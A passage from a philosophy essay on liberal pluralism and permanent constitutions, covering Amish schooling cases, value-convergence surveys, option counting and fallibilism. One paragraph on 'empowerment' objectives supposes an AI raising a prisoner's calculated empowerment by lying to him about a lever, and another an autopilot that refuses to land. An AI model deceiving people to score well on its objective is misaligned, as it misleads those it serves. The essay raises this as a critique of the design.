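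Autonomy liberals face their own difficulty, because they often present their concern for children as neutral between ways of life. Ebels-Duggan, in *How Not to Solve the Liberal Dilemma of Childrearing*, argues that it is not. She criticizes Joel Feinberg's claim that children have a right to an open future. Every good parent closes some options, she points out. Parents who teach a child that other people matter, for example, hope she will grow up unable to take complete selfishness seriously. Parents have to rely on their own views about which options are worthwhile to decide which to leave open. An Amish mother who thinks only one way of life is good does not believe she is depriving her daughter of anything valuable by closing off the others.

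Ebels-Duggan concludes that critics of the Amish must be objecting to what the Amish teach. A critic might accept that farming in devotion to God is a good life but deny that it is the only one. That is a disagreement about what makes a life good, and a state that intervenes for that reason takes a side. Intervention might still be right, as it would be if parents taught their sons that husbands may beat their wives. But the state would have to defend the values it was protecting, and couldn't claim only to be keeping the child's options open.

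### Wisconsin v. Yoder

American courts have repeatedly had to decide how much exposure to the outside world a religious community must allow its children. In the leading case, three Wisconsin fathers refused to send their children to school after the eighth grade, although state law required attendance until age sixteen. Jonas Yoder and Wallace Miller belonged to the Old Order Amish and Adin Yutzy to the Conservative Amish Mennonite Church, according to Chief Justice Warren Burger's opinion, excerpted in Teaching American History's *Wisconsin v. Yoder*. A local court fined them five dollars each. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that the state could not force Amish parents to send their children to high school.

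The fathers feared the ordinary life of the high school, such as competition for grades, worldly classmates and the prestige of science. They did not claim that the school would attack their religion. Burger agreed that it would place teenagers in "an environment hostile to Amish beliefs" at the age when they were learning to be Amish, and would pressure them to conform. He held that a law that looks neutral can fail to be neutral if it burdens a religion too heavily. He was also impressed that the Amish had supported themselves for centuries and trained their teenagers in farming and housework.

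Three justices who agreed with the result found the case closer than Burger did. Byron White, writing for them, pointed out that many Amish children leave and must make their way in the larger world (Morgan 1986, *Wisconsin v. Yoder 406 U.S. 205 (1972)*). William Douglas dissented in part because he thought the children's own wishes should decide the matter. Only Yoder's daughter Frieda had testified about her wishes. Douglas complained that the Court's opinions were "full of talk" about the power of parents, although children had interests of their own that the Constitution could protect (quoted in Foster 2009, *Wisconsin v. Yoder (1972)*). Potter Stewart answered that nothing in the record showed that the children disagreed with their parents. If Okin is right, though, the silence of a fifteen-year-old from a closed community is weak evidence of what she would want if she knew more.

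*Yoder* also left open who else could claim an exemption. Burger wrote that Henry David Thoreau, the American writer who withdrew to a cabin by Walden Pond, would not have qualified, because his reasons were philosophical and personal. Weinstock makes a related point by imagining an island where everyone shares one religion but half the people want to wear its headdress in public. When the legislature bans the headdress in schools, the courts uphold the ban. A century later, after some of the dissenters have founded a separate church, a court exempts its members from the ban. The value at stake was the same both times, but the objectors had become a distinct group. Under rules like these, an organised religion has a better chance of getting an exemption than a solitary dissenter with the same convictions.

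### Mozert v. Hawkins County

In *Mozert v. Hawkins County Board of Education* (1987), fundamentalist Christian parents in Tennessee who didn't want to live apart from the rest of society objected to the reading textbooks used in the public schools. They disliked, among other things, stories about magic and telepathy and a passage in which a girl reads while a boy cooks. Some schools at first gave their children other books, but the school board then required everyone to use the approved series and suspended pupils who refused. A trial judge ruled that the children could leave the class and learn reading at home, but a federal appeals court reversed his decision.

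Chief Judge Pierce Lively reasoned that the school had asked the children to read and discuss the stories, but not to believe them or act on them, and that exposure to ideas alone did not burden anyone's religion. He distinguished *Yoder* because the Amish wanted to keep their children out of the modern world, whereas these parents wanted theirs to succeed in it. One of his two colleagues, Danny Boggs, thought that the school had burdened the families' religion, but that Supreme Court precedent allowed it to.

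The parents' complaint was more interesting than the court's answer suggests. Vicki Frost, one of the mothers, testified that her children should not encounter other religious views without being told that those views were wrong. A public school could not do that without taking sides on religion. But a textbook that presents many beliefs in the same friendly tone suggests that a reasonable person might hold any of them, which Frost denied. The textbooks could treat Methodists and Buddhists neutrally and still favor people who think there are many acceptable ways to live over people who think there is only one.

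### Mahmoud v. Taylor

The question reached the US Supreme Court in *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025). Montgomery County, Maryland, which has more than 160,000 pupils, had introduced five storybooks with gay or transgender characters for children aged about five to eleven. In one, a prince falls in love with a knight and the kingdom celebrates their wedding. At first, the school board told parents when teachers would use the books and let them take their children out of those lessons. In March 2023 it ended the arrangement, partly because the growing number of requests was disrupting classes and partly because it thought seeing classmates walk out would stigmatise other children. Muslim, Catholic and Orthodox parents were among those who sued.

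The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court rules parents can opt out children from LGBTQ storybooks* explains that a lower court had found no burden on the parents' religion because nobody was coercing them to change their beliefs or what they taught at home. The Supreme Court disagreed, six to three, and granted a preliminary injunction requiring the board to warn the parents about the lessons and let their children miss them while the case continued. Justice Samuel Alito held that a government burdens parents' religion if it requires their children to sit through teaching that poses "a very real threat of undermining" the family's beliefs, whether or not the lessons could be described as "exposure". He also refused to treat *Yoder* as a special rule for the Amish.

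Alito thought the lessons went beyond exposure in any case. The board's guidance suggested that if a pupil said a character "can't be a boy if he was born a girl", the teacher should reply that the comment was hurtful. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, argued that mere exposure to ideas does not violate the Constitution, according to Supreme Court Case Tracker's *Mahmoud v. Taylor*. The case is a poor test of mere exposure, because a teacher who calls a child's belief hurtful is criticizing that belief as well as presenting another.

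The guidance also suggested an answer for parents who asked whether the school wanted children to reject what they learned at home. Teachers could say that the aim was to show "that there is no one 'right' or 'normal' way to be". This contradicts what some parents believe, namely that God has laid down a right way to be, though the board evidently regarded it as reassuring. Frost had made much the same complaint, and Ebels-Duggan's argument explains why it has force. The belief that many ways of life are acceptable is itself a belief about how to live, and children can absorb it from lessons that never state it.

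Letting children leave the room allows parents to decide whether their children hear the lessons, though it does not make the lessons neutral. Uddin (2025), in *When inclusion becomes compulsion*, sees the ruling as a measured response to life in a pluralist society, since it does not allow anyone to remove gay and transgender people from the schools. Other pupils can still read the books. The arrangement is a small burden if a few families use it and a larger one if many do. It also does not help a child who disagrees with her parents, which was Douglas's worry. One pupil asked the Montgomery board to let students like her miss material that went against her religion. A board member later wondered aloud how far the girl was "parroting dogma" learned from her parents, a question people could also ask about a child who repeated what her teacher had said.

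Not all liberal countries give parents this much control. In 2006 the European Court of Human Rights rejected a complaint from Christian parents in Germany who wanted to homeschool their children, and accepted the German courts' aim of preventing "parallel societies". An Amish family could keep its teenagers out of school in the United States but not in Germany, although both countries have liberal constitutions.

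### What Amish growth can show

The growth of the Amish is evidence against the claim that liberal societies slowly dissolve illiberal communities. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that 421,200 Amish lived in North America in June 2026, 32% more than in 2017. They had founded 43 new settlements in the previous year, and no existing ones had dissolved. Almost all the growth comes from their own children. Couples have five or more on average, and at least 85% of the children join the church as young adults. According to the profile, the population doubles about every twenty years. The growth since 2017 implies a doubling time of about 22 years, and the latest annual increase of 2.5% implies 28, though estimates for a single year are rough.

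These figures are strong evidence that some illiberal groups can survive in a liberal state, but weaker evidence that their members are content. Suppose every couple has five children, and all who stay marry within the community. The community keeps its size if two of the five stay, a retention rate of only 40%. It grows by a quarter each generation if half stay, and more than doubles if 85% do. With high birth rates, a community can grow even if many of its members are unhappy, so its retention rate is better evidence of contentment than its growth.

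The retention rate has limits too. It counts young people who join, so it doesn't account for those who later leave. It also doesn't show why people stay. Bader points out that a community's stability is evidence that its members think it the best available only if they could leave without coercion or serious hardship. An Amish eighteen-year-old has usually been out of school for about four years, and someone who leaves after baptism may find that her family will no longer eat with her. Some of those who stay would leave if it were easy, but the retention rate doesn't show how many.

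The Amish may also be an unusually easy case for a liberal state. They seek few converts and do not want to govern anyone else. Their faith requires adults to choose baptism, so the right not to join is already part of their religion. A group that punished people for leaving the faith they were born into would have a much harder time under the same laws. Looking only at growing groups like the Amish also leaves out those that dwindled or died out. The Shakers, a celibate Christian sect that had several thousand members in the nineteenth century, have shrunk to a handful because they depended on converts and attracted too few.

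The figures also don't measure how much the Amish have changed. The profile counts only groups that use horse-drawn transport, so a congregation that started driving cars would drop out of the total. The Amish start new settlements partly to find specialised work off the farm, which suggests that some have already adapted to the economy around them.

If the Amish doubled every twenty years for three centuries, there would be nearly 14 billion of them. Something would stop the growth long before that, but the size of the group still matters. The Amish refuse military service and rely on other citizens to defend the country that protects their way of life. A liberal state can easily exempt 400,000 people from duties and schooling that it expects of others, but it could not exempt most of its population and remain a state that offers such exemptions.

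### Consciences and the plurality of values

A community could survive under liberal rules and still object to its neighbours' reasons for tolerating it. Schliesser, prompted by Kukathas's remarks on conscience, complains that MacAskill would preserve a plurality of values without accepting deep moral disagreement. He thinks people may suspect MacAskill of promoting ends that go against many consciences, such as human enhancement. He finds it odd that MacAskill's book seems never to use the word "conscience", since its main example of moral progress is the Quaker campaign against slavery inspired by Benjamin Lay, who appealed to conscience. He also complains that MacAskill's "we" would act partly as humanity's legislator without anyone's consent, and predicts indignation and political resistance.

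The difference between preserving values and respecting consciences would matter most once the exploring was over. Suppose people studied the Amish carefully and concluded that the Amish had nothing more to teach them. The reason for preserving a plurality of values would no longer apply to the Amish, but someone who tolerates them out of respect for conscience would have as much reason as before to leave them alone. Weinstock notices a similar weakness in the position of toleration liberals who rely on value pluralism, because they have to regard the Amish as mistaken in thinking there is one right way to live. Galston replies that some real goods depend on illusions, but the Amish do not think of their faith as a useful illusion and would be unlikely to welcome toleration on those terms.

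Respect for conscience also needs a limit. Lay believed as a matter of conscience that slaveholders must free the people they owned, and some slaveholders no doubt kept them with a clear conscience. Kukathas's principle is that nobody should have to act against their conscience, which does not entitle anyone to control what other people do. An Amish father could therefore refuse to have his children genetically enhanced, but he could not demand that other parents refuse too. If enhanced people came to run the whole economy, his refusal might leave his children no chance of a life outside the farm.

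### Who is excluded, changed and left alone

Permanent liberal rules would exclude any community that insists on ruling outsiders or on keeping its adult members by force. The fourth premise is right about this, and liberals should say so. Most defenders of closed communities ask instead for authority over their own children, and here the rules would change communities more often than they destroyed them. A village changes when its daughters learn at school that they may leave, even if they all stay, because the elders' authority then rests partly on the daughters' willingness to accept it. Some communities can absorb that change, as the Amish do by asking young adults to choose baptism. Others believe obedience is owed from birth, and for them the change might mean losing what they most wanted to preserve.

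The communities most likely to be left alone are small, peaceful, organised as religions and willing to let members leave. How they are treated also depends on which liberals wrote the rules. At present, a community that dislikes one country's rules can sometimes look for a country with rules it prefers. In the 1920s thousands of Old Colony Mennonites, a group with the same Anabaptist roots as the Amish, left Canada for Mexico after provincial governments made their children attend English-language public schools. If one set of liberal rules covered every settled planet, a community in their position would have nowhere to go unless those rules accommodated it.

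## Which futures are closed off, and whether openness can be measured

The fourth premise also covers futures that no existing community is trying to bring about. Goldstein and Salib's liberal galaxy would contain an enormous range of lives, but some kinds of civilisation could not arise in it. A critic who thinks one of those might be the best humanity could achieve has reason to object before the rules become permanent. Liberals usually reply that pluralism at least keeps more futures open than any alternative. To show this, they have to compare sets of possible futures without first deciding which futures matter.

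### Four kinds of closed future

The clearest case is a world united in one faith or ideal. Liberal rules allow people to create such a world by persuasion but not by law, and keeping it united would be difficult. If one person in a million lost the faith in a population of ten billion, there would be ten thousand unbelievers, all free to publish, found congregations and raise children. Rawls thought a society could keep everyone loyal to a single comprehensive doctrine only through the oppressive use of state power. If he was right, unanimity is possible under liberal rules but very unlikely to last. Believers would still have worship and fellowship, but some of them value unanimity itself, because they think a whole people should stand before God together.

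Permanent pluralism also rules out a final settlement, even one that everybody agrees to. People could converge on Ord's final answer and act on it, but they could not bind their successors. This matters little while everyone still agrees, but it matters more when the agreement is a bargain between people who don't share values. Two groups with different worldviews might divide up the galaxies, with one leaving its half as wilderness and the other filling its half with happy minds. The wilderness group would give up half of what it wants in exchange for a promise about the rest. If a later majority can break the promise, the group may do better by fighting for everything now. Liberal societies can offer a good deal of security, since they enforce property rights and contracts, some of them for centuries. But a society committed to having no final settlement would have to refuse a treaty that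 no future electorate could revise.

Other futures need most of the available resources to go to one good. In *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that only a narrow range of likely futures captures most of the value humanity could achieve, unless people make a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcomes. Pluralism might miss that range if value is proportional to resources and one use of a star is worth a thousand times as much as any other. A society that gives 5% of its stars to this use would then get about 5% of the achievable value. The other 95% would add less than 0.1%, even if everyone living around them is content.

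Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that great futures are not necessarily unlikely just because few possible futures are great. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. People who recognised the best use of a star could likewise pursue it, and under liberal rules they could buy stars from owners who cared little about distant galaxies. Pluralism would close off this future only if too few people recognised the best use or too many owners refused to sell. The assumption that value is proportional to resources is also contested. If each additional unit of a good adds less value, the best future contains many kinds of goods, and a civilisation devoted to only one would not achieve it.

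The last kind of closed future is one built on values that lose under competition. These values can disappear even if no rule forbids them.

### How competition narrows values that nobody bans

Hanson thinks much of the world's cultural variety has already gone. In *Our Big Oops*, he writes that three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures. War, famine and disease tested them often, and neighbours soon replaced any culture whose customs stopped working. Those cultures gave way to a few hundred national ones and then to a single elite culture that dominates the world. Cultures now rarely die, so little corrects harmful drift in the elite culture's norms. Hanson compares humanity to a driver speeding up on a winding road as the steering becomes less responsive.

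Hanson thinks the main remaining pressure is the difference in birth rates. He expects small, insular and fertile groups, such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly observant Jews), to dominate the world within a few centuries. They would then become rich and peaceful, form a new monoculture and begin to drift too. Hanson offers no measurements to support his history, and he probably exaggerates in describing a single elite culture. But he gives a plausible account of how the range of values could shrink without a dictator or a plan. He sees no attractive remedy. Splitting the world into insular groups would help, but it would be hard to enforce and would hinder innovation, and the alternative of more poverty, war and disease would do obvious harm.

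Unlike Hanson, who worries about weak selection, Carlsmith worries about strong selection. In a 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, he starts from the idea that competition rewards power, which is not the same as goodness. Anyone willing to give up something good for more power may gain an advantage. Sometimes everyone loses, as when two powers race to settle the universe and burn resources that both would rather save. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about such cases because both sides would gain from an agreement to slow down.

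Carlsmith is less hopeful about competitors with nothing to gain from an agreement. Normally, someone who wants to fill the universe with happy minds can copy the strategy of someone who wants to fill it with paperclips, because both gather stars in the same way and differ only in how they use them at the end. Good values would then have no built-in disadvantage, an idea the AI researcher Paul Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption. Carlsmith thinks it could fail against locust-like values, which aim only at growing and consuming as fast as possible. A power with such values might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Rivals who wanted the galaxy for anything else would not copy this strategy, and they could offer that power nothing to make it stop. A power might also be handicapped by refusing to lie, protecting frail biological humans, or checking that its descendants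 still share its values, since its rivals can avoid doing these things.

Even a slight handicap could be decisive over the periods that interest longtermists. If a group starts with 1% of all resources and its holdings grow 1% a year faster than everyone else's, it will own 99% after about 920 years. With an advantage of 0.1% a year, it would need about 9,200 years, which is still short compared with a million. This holds only if the same group keeps its advantage throughout. Carlsmith notes that competition is rarely so simple, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. Several value systems might therefore survive in different environments.

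He also thinks a world of locusts might not be worthless. Its inhabitants would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, so they might be conscious, and their strategies might remain varied. But he thinks the risk is serious enough that the best futures probably require people to restrain competition, at least from those who want power for its own sake. This remedy frightens him too, and he compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that none could overthrow him.

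A liberal who accepts Carlsmith's argument has to choose which futures to lose. If the rules let every value system grow freely, the gentler ones may vanish, though nobody intends it. Forbidding some value systems from growing closes off futures deliberately, and somebody must decide which ones to restrict. That decision is likely to be at least as contested as a right to leave one's village.

### Whether values are converging

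Surveys offer some evidence on whether the world's values are narrowing now. Jackson and Medvedev (2024) used the World Values Survey, which has questioned people in successive waves since 1981. They took the 40 questions about values that appeared in all seven waves and the 76 countries that took part more than once, which gave them answers from 406,185 people. For each question, they measured how far apart the countries' average answers were. The averages moved further apart on 27 of the 40. Across all 40, variation rose by 28%, according to Talhelm (2026), in *Is modernization widening cultural differences?*

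Countries diverged most on questions about personal freedom. Variation between countries rose by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 61% on euthanasia and by 42% on whether children should learn obedience. Between each country's first and most recent surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

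More countries joined the survey over time, which could have created the appearance of divergence. But Jackson and Medvedev also found divergence among 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. In that group, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, with no significant change after that, so the divergence seems to have slowed.

Countries' values can move in the same direction and still grow apart if some change much faster than others. *Global Cultural Change and Anxiety in Children and Adolescents* cites an earlier analysis in which 39 of 53 countries moved towards values such as self-expression between 1960 and 2011. Between 2000 and about 2020, average income doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong, and people in both became more accepting of homosexuality. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong,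 which widened the gap by half.

Talhelm suggests that modernisation sometimes gives people the resources to express values they already had. As further evidence, he notes that Chinese provinces with a history of rice farming tend to have more collectivist households, such as those with three generations under one roof. This correlation rose from 0.18 in 1982 to 0.38 in 2020, even though the economies of the rice-growing provinces grew slightly faster than those of the wheat-growing ones. China has only about thirty provinces, so a change of that size could be due to chance. Talhelm also acknowledges strong evidence of convergence in other areas. By one estimate, a language dies out every ten days, and modernisation has brought more divorce and fewer births in very different cultures.

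Education may be another force for convergence. LSE's *Higher education linked to Western cultural values worldwide* (2026) describes a study by Cindel White and Michael Muthukrishna of nearly 270,000 people in 95 countries. In 70% of the countries, more educated people had values significantly closer to those of Americans than less educated people did. They were no closer to the values of China, Russia or India. Income and social status did not show the same pattern, which suggests schooling itself may be responsible, though a survey of this kind cannot prove it. In *World Value Drift*, Hanson calls the divergence found by Jackson and Medvedev "mildly good news" for diversity, but he thinks the world's elites are probably closer to the Western trend and that other people tend to follow elites eventually.

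The divergence between countries shouldn't much reassure a critic of liberal pluralism, because Pakistan and Australia have different governments, schools and laws, whereas permanent liberal rules would cover both. Disagreement within countries is a better guide to what happens among people who share a set of rules, and Jackson and Medvedev found that it followed no general trend, rising in some countries and falling in others. Swedes and Norwegians have come to agree more about the acceptability of divorce and abortion, but people in China and Ghana have come to agree more about other values. People who agree that divorce is acceptable can also still live very differently. Four decades of surveys therefore give no clear sign that liberal institutions make people's values more alike than other institutions do, though they can't rule out the kind of slow effect that Hanson and Carlsmith fear.

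### Counting options

Liberals could admit all four closures and still argue that every lasting order closes off some futures and that theirs closes off the fewest. "Fewest" suggests counting. In 1990 the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proved that some innocent-looking assumptions about freedom of choice leave no alternative to counting. They asked how to rank sets of options by the freedom they offer, and imposed three conditions:

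1. Any two sets with only one option each offer equal freedom, because neither gives a choice.
2. Two different options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets does not change how they compare.

Only one ranking satisfies all three. The set with more options offers more freedom, and sets of the same size tie.

For example, a choice between painting and farming must tie with a choice between trade and prayer. Painting alone ties with trade alone, by the first condition. Adding farming to both preserves the tie, so painting and farming tie with trade and farming. Farming alone also ties with prayer alone, and adding trade to both means that trade and farming tie with trade and prayer. The same steps work for larger sets of equal size, and the second condition puts a bigger set above a smaller one, so the ranking depends only on the number of options.

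Pattanaik and Xu thought the result cast doubt on their assumptions, especially the third, which ignores how similar options are, so they did not recommend counting. A traveller who can take only a blue car has as much freedom as one who can take only a train. If a red car becomes available to both, the third assumption implies that they are still equally free, even though the first can choose only between two colours of car and the second can choose between a car and a train.

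The number of options in a future also depends on where one option stops and the next begins. The table compares two invented futures, one liberal and one traditional. The liberal future offers careers people choose and congregations they may leave. The traditional one offers crafts people inherit, a faith everyone shares for life, and vows the law enforces.

| How an observer divides the options | Liberal future | Traditional future | Which has more |
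|---|---|---|---|
| Broad kinds of life | 2 | 3 | Traditional |
| Careers split into art, science and trade | 4 | 3 | Liberal |
| Vows also split into poverty, silence and obedience | 4 | 5 | Traditional |

Both futures are the same in every row. A liberal might object that enforceable vows of silence and poverty are too similar to count separately, but a monk might say the same of careers in painting and chemistry.

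One possible remedy is to weight options by how much they differ, but somebody would have to decide which differences matter. Ian Carter has proposed measuring freedom by the physical extent of the actions open to a person, so that the measure doesn't depend on how people describe their options. But two futures could allow the same physical movements and still differ in whether a vow is binding, which is the difference the monk cares about most. Schmidt's comparison of options to money, taken from Carter, doesn't help decide who has more options, because ways of life don't come in units as money does.

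### The child's right to an open future

Philosophers of education had a version of this dispute long before longtermists did. In 1980 Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, set out the right to an open future that Ebels-Duggan criticises. He thought that adults can violate some of a child's rights before she is able to use them. A two-month-old baby cannot walk down the pavement, but anyone who cut off her legs would already have violated her right to do so. People alive now are in a somewhat similar position towards later generations, because they can settle questions that those generations would otherwise answer for themselves.

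In *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, Millum distinguishes three readings of Feinberg's right. On the strong reading, children should reach adulthood with as many options as possible. On the moderate one, they should have a reasonable range. The weak reading protects only the capacities they need to choose for themselves, such as the ability to reason. Millum argues that the strong reading fits Feinberg's reasoning best but is implausible. He imagines a sect that admits only people baptised as infants. A father who refuses free baptism for his daughter closes that option to her forever, but hardly anyone would say he has violated her rights. Nor would they say so of a mother who takes a good job in another city where the school teaches one fewer foreign language. If parents also had to supply the means to use every adult freedom, they would have to give each child enough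 money to start a newspaper.

The moderate reading is far more plausible, and most writers who cite Feinberg adopt it. But it leaves open which range of options is reasonable. Like Ebels-Duggan, Millum thinks that people must first judge which options matter, and he adds that the appeal to openness then adds nothing to that judgment. He later went further in *No right to an open future* (Millum 2025), where he finds no compelling argument for such a right and thinks that whatever is sound in the idea follows from children's interests or from other, undisputed rights.

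Some civilisations, like the infant-only sect, might be possible only if people commit to them early, before their descendants have learned to live any other way. A long period of liberal exploration would close off those futures, just as the father closed off the sect, and for equally respectable reasons. If nobody thinks the father must keep every option open, a liberal need not think humanity must either. But she does need to explain why the futures she keeps open are the important ones.

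Millum also questions whether anyone can violate a person's autonomy before that person has any. He argues that respecting autonomy means respecting what someone decides now. If a man lends you his pen today, it doesn't matter that he would have refused yesterday. People who have not been born have decided nothing. This is a good reason to doubt that parents violate a child's future autonomy merely by shaping what she will want. But it does little to justify imposing a permanent constitution, because AI-controlled police who enforced it in a thousand years would be overriding the decisions of adults alive then.

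The philosopher Frank Dietrich raises a different difficulty. Some options available among the Amish don't exist in the wider society, even though he agrees that the modern majority culture offers young adults many more options than a traditional religious community. A teenager who goes to high school, as Wisconsin wanted the Amish children in *Yoder* to do, may gain a hundred possible careers but lose the chance of a life in which farming and worship were never one choice among many. Dietrich concludes that a state trying to give every child the largest possible set of options cannot remain neutral and has to rely on the ideal of an autonomous life. He thinks that ideal causes its own problems, so he would mostly leave fundamentalist communities to educate their own children.

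Even Dietrich's claim that the majority offers "many more" options relies on a count, although few people would dispute it in this case. Nobody needs to count when one set of options includes the other, but if each has something the other lacks, somebody must decide what the options are worth before having more of them can make up for losing a particular one.

### The autopilot that would not land

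Some AI researchers hoped to avoid that decision by building machines that could help people without first working out what those people value. One approach was to have the machine increase a person's ability to bring about many different outcomes. The researchers measured this ability by "empowerment", the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can convey about what it will later sense. If nothing the agent does affects what it will sense, its empowerment is zero. If chance plays no part and the agent can produce *n* distinguishable outcomes, its empowerment is log₂ *n* bits, so eight outcomes give three bits and sixteen give four.

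In this simple case, empowerment ranks situations exactly as Pattanaik and Xu's rule does, because the logarithm rises with the number of outcomes. It also shares the rule's problem of deciding which outcomes are distinct. Cutting an apple into eight gives a hungry person more pieces to pick up, but she can no longer pick up a whole apple. Whether cutting it increases her empowerment depends on how the programmer describes the apple's possible states. The measure can also go wrong if the machine calculates it from what the person believes. A prisoner who thinks a lever opens his cell has more empowerment by that calculation than one who knows it doesn't, so the machine could raise a prisoner's calculated empowerment by lying to him about the lever.

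Empowerment has caused trouble in shared control of aircraft as well. A hovering aircraft can go in many directions, and landing gives up most of those options. An autopilot that gives too much weight to keeping the pilot's options open will therefore keep hovering while the pilot tries to land. Designers can have the autopilot estimate where the pilot wants to go and take that into account, but they must then decide how much weight to give the estimate, which requires judging when options are worth giving up.

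A civilisation that valued open futures above everything else would have the same defect. Any star it used for one purpose would be unavailable for others, so it would have a reason never to use any. Liberal pluralism mostly avoids this because it lets individuals and groups commit themselves while society as a whole stays uncommitted. A woman can take vows, and a town can spend a century building a cathedral. But a world united in one faith, or a settlement that binds everyone, would require all of society to commit. Liberal rules prevent that commitment, which leaves people who want those futures in the same position as the pilot.

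### Comparisons that need no count

Some claims about openness hold however anyone divides up the options. Extinction leaves humanity no futures, so any order in which people survive is more open. A regime that destroyed its subjects' ability to reason would close off every future that depends on reasoning, including those that devout people want. These cases fit Millum's weak reading, which protects capacities rather than particular options. Theocrats, liberals and supporters of the long reflection could all accept these claims.

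Another way to compare openness is to look at which societies can turn into which others. If people in a liberal society could later choose a theocracy, every future open to the theocracy would also be open to the liberal society. If the theocracy allowed no way back, the liberal society would have further futures that the theocracy lacked, and so would be more open. Dividing the options more finely would not reverse this result.

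The comparison is imperfect because how a society reaches a future matters. A theocracy founded by the descendants of liberals would have a different history from one founded today, and its members might never have the innocence of people who had known nothing else. The comparison also considers only which futures are possible. A liberal society that could turn into a theocracy at any moment would have many futures open to it but probably soon lose most of them.

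Even so, this is a better argument for liberal openness than any based on counting futures, but it works only if the liberal rules can be changed. If the rules permanently forbid people from choosing a theocracy, neither society's futures include all of the other's, and the liberal again needs a way to weigh one set against the other. A very demanding amendment procedure would preserve the argument while making a hasty and irreversible choice less likely. An AI guard that blocked every amendment allowing theocracy would defeat the argument, and the liberal would have to defend the guarded order by claiming that the futures it protects are better, not more numerous.

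## Whether a commitment to correcting errors is different

Liberals have another reply to the strong conclusion that a permanent liberal constitution is as bad as a permanent theocracy. Unlike a theocracy, which fixes an answer to how people should live, a liberal constitution leaves that question open and fixes the means by which people discover that their answers are wrong. If every generation makes serious moral mistakes, keeping those means seems much safer than keeping any particular answer.

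### Fallibility as a reason for openness

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that anyone who silences an opinion because he is sure it is false treats his own certainty as absolute certainty. Mill considered the objection that governments rightly levy taxes and fight wars on fallible judgement, so they may also ban doctrines they judge harmful. He answered that acting on a belief that has survived open criticism is very different from protecting a belief against criticism. A government that fights a war while the war's critics speak freely can still discover that the war is a mistake, but if it jails them, it loses its best reason for thinking that the war is right.

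Mill made no exception for beliefs that hold society together. He thought that people who would protect a doctrine from criticism because it is useful still claim infallibility, since its usefulness is as open to dispute as its truth. Liberals who banned attacks on liberal principles for the good of society would be making the same mistake.

Popper applied similar reasoning to governments. In *From the archives*, an essay for The Economist, Popper (1988) complained that political philosophers since Plato had asked who should rule. He wanted them to ask how a state can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed, and the best answer he knew was to let a majority vote the government out. He did not claim that majorities are usually right. He quoted Pericles, the Athenian statesman, who said that only a few people may originate a policy but everyone can judge it.

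The physicist David Deutsch has asked whether "the moral imperative not to destroy the means of correcting mistakes" could be the only one, with all of morality resting on it. Quotewise reproduces the line, and the podcast episode *Ep 221* traces it to a conversation between Socrates and the god Hermes in Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity*. The idea is hard to believe as a complete theory of morality, since torturing one prisoner for fun would be wrong even if it left every means of correction intact. But a liberal can answer the critic with the more modest claim that destroying those means is an especially serious wrong.

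Deutsch also explains how a lasting institution can remain open to change. In *Why It's Good To Be Wrong* (Nautilus, 2013), he writes that traditions such as free speech and elections survive because people keep criticising them, and that this criticism sometimes improves them, as when a country extends the vote.

Goldstein and Salib make a similar case for democracy. People who lose an election accept the result because they expect to have another chance, so every policy is provisional. Voters may know little about policy, since one vote rarely decides the outcome, but they only need to notice that things are going badly. They can also change the institutions.

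Popper's essay shows why it matters that voting rules can be changed. He opposed proportional representation because a governing party that loses votes may stay in office by finding a small coalition partner. Many stable democracies use proportional representation anyway. People who agree that voters should be able to dismiss bad governments can therefore disagree about which rules best allow it, and a constitution that ruled out changing the voting system might make a mistake permanent.

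### How firmly a fallibilist can hold the rule

Popper exempted one rule from change. He thought no majority, however large, should have the right to abolish the rule of law that lets people dismiss their government. He based this on the evil of dictatorship, "which is certain", but that certainty fits awkwardly with his view that people could be wrong about almost anything. He added that even a benevolent dictator would rob everyone else of their responsibility, and so of their human rights and duties, though a devout subject of a holy king might not feel deprived of them.

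A fallibilist can defend elections, without claiming certainty, by comparing two possible mistakes. If a society keeps elections when it would be better off without them, it can find this out and abolish them, but if it abolishes elections when it needed them, it may have no peaceful way to get them back. This comparison assumes that people can abolish elections. If AI-controlled police enforced them forever, keeping them by mistake would be irreversible too. A liberal could still prefer that arrangement because so much else would remain correctable, but she would have to claim great confidence in elections. Her fallibility is a much better reason to make the means of correction hard to abolish than to make them impossible to abolish.

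In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, the philosophers Porter and Gibbons use fallibilism to question democracy itself. They point out that most voters know little about politics, have little incentive to reason well about it, and tend to reward politicians for benefits they can see before the next election. They think these flaws give some reason to doubt that democracy is always best at preventing human extinction or permanent oppression, even though other systems may be worse and they don't claim to know which would be best. They suggest "political experimentalism", which would allow people to try some non-democratic systems.

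This is a serious objection to Goldstein and Salib's argument, because voters can notice inflation and vote out the government, but nobody would survive an extinction to learn from it. Against such dangers, a society has to make good choices beforehand, which Porter and Gibbons think is what voters do worst. However, trying a non-democratic system is an experiment only if somebody can end it when it fails. The experimenters would still need a way to remove bad rulers without violence, even if they decided that national elections were not the best way to do it.

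### The Peircean argument

The arguments so far depend on people admitting that they might be wrong. Drawing on the nineteenth-century American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, the philosophers Cheryl Misak and Robert Talisse argue that anyone with beliefs is already committed to openness, whether or not they admit it. If Misak and Talisse are right, liberal rules rest on commitments that theocrats share, which casts doubt on the critic's third premise.

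*Truth, Pragmatism, and Democracy* sets out Misak's argument roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who genuinely believes something cares whether it is true.
2. Anyone who cares whether a belief is true wants to test it against reasons and evidence.
3. Anyone who wants to test a belief must value what other people can contribute, because they may have evidence against it.
4. Anyone who values other people's contributions is committed to liberal freedoms and a democratic political system.
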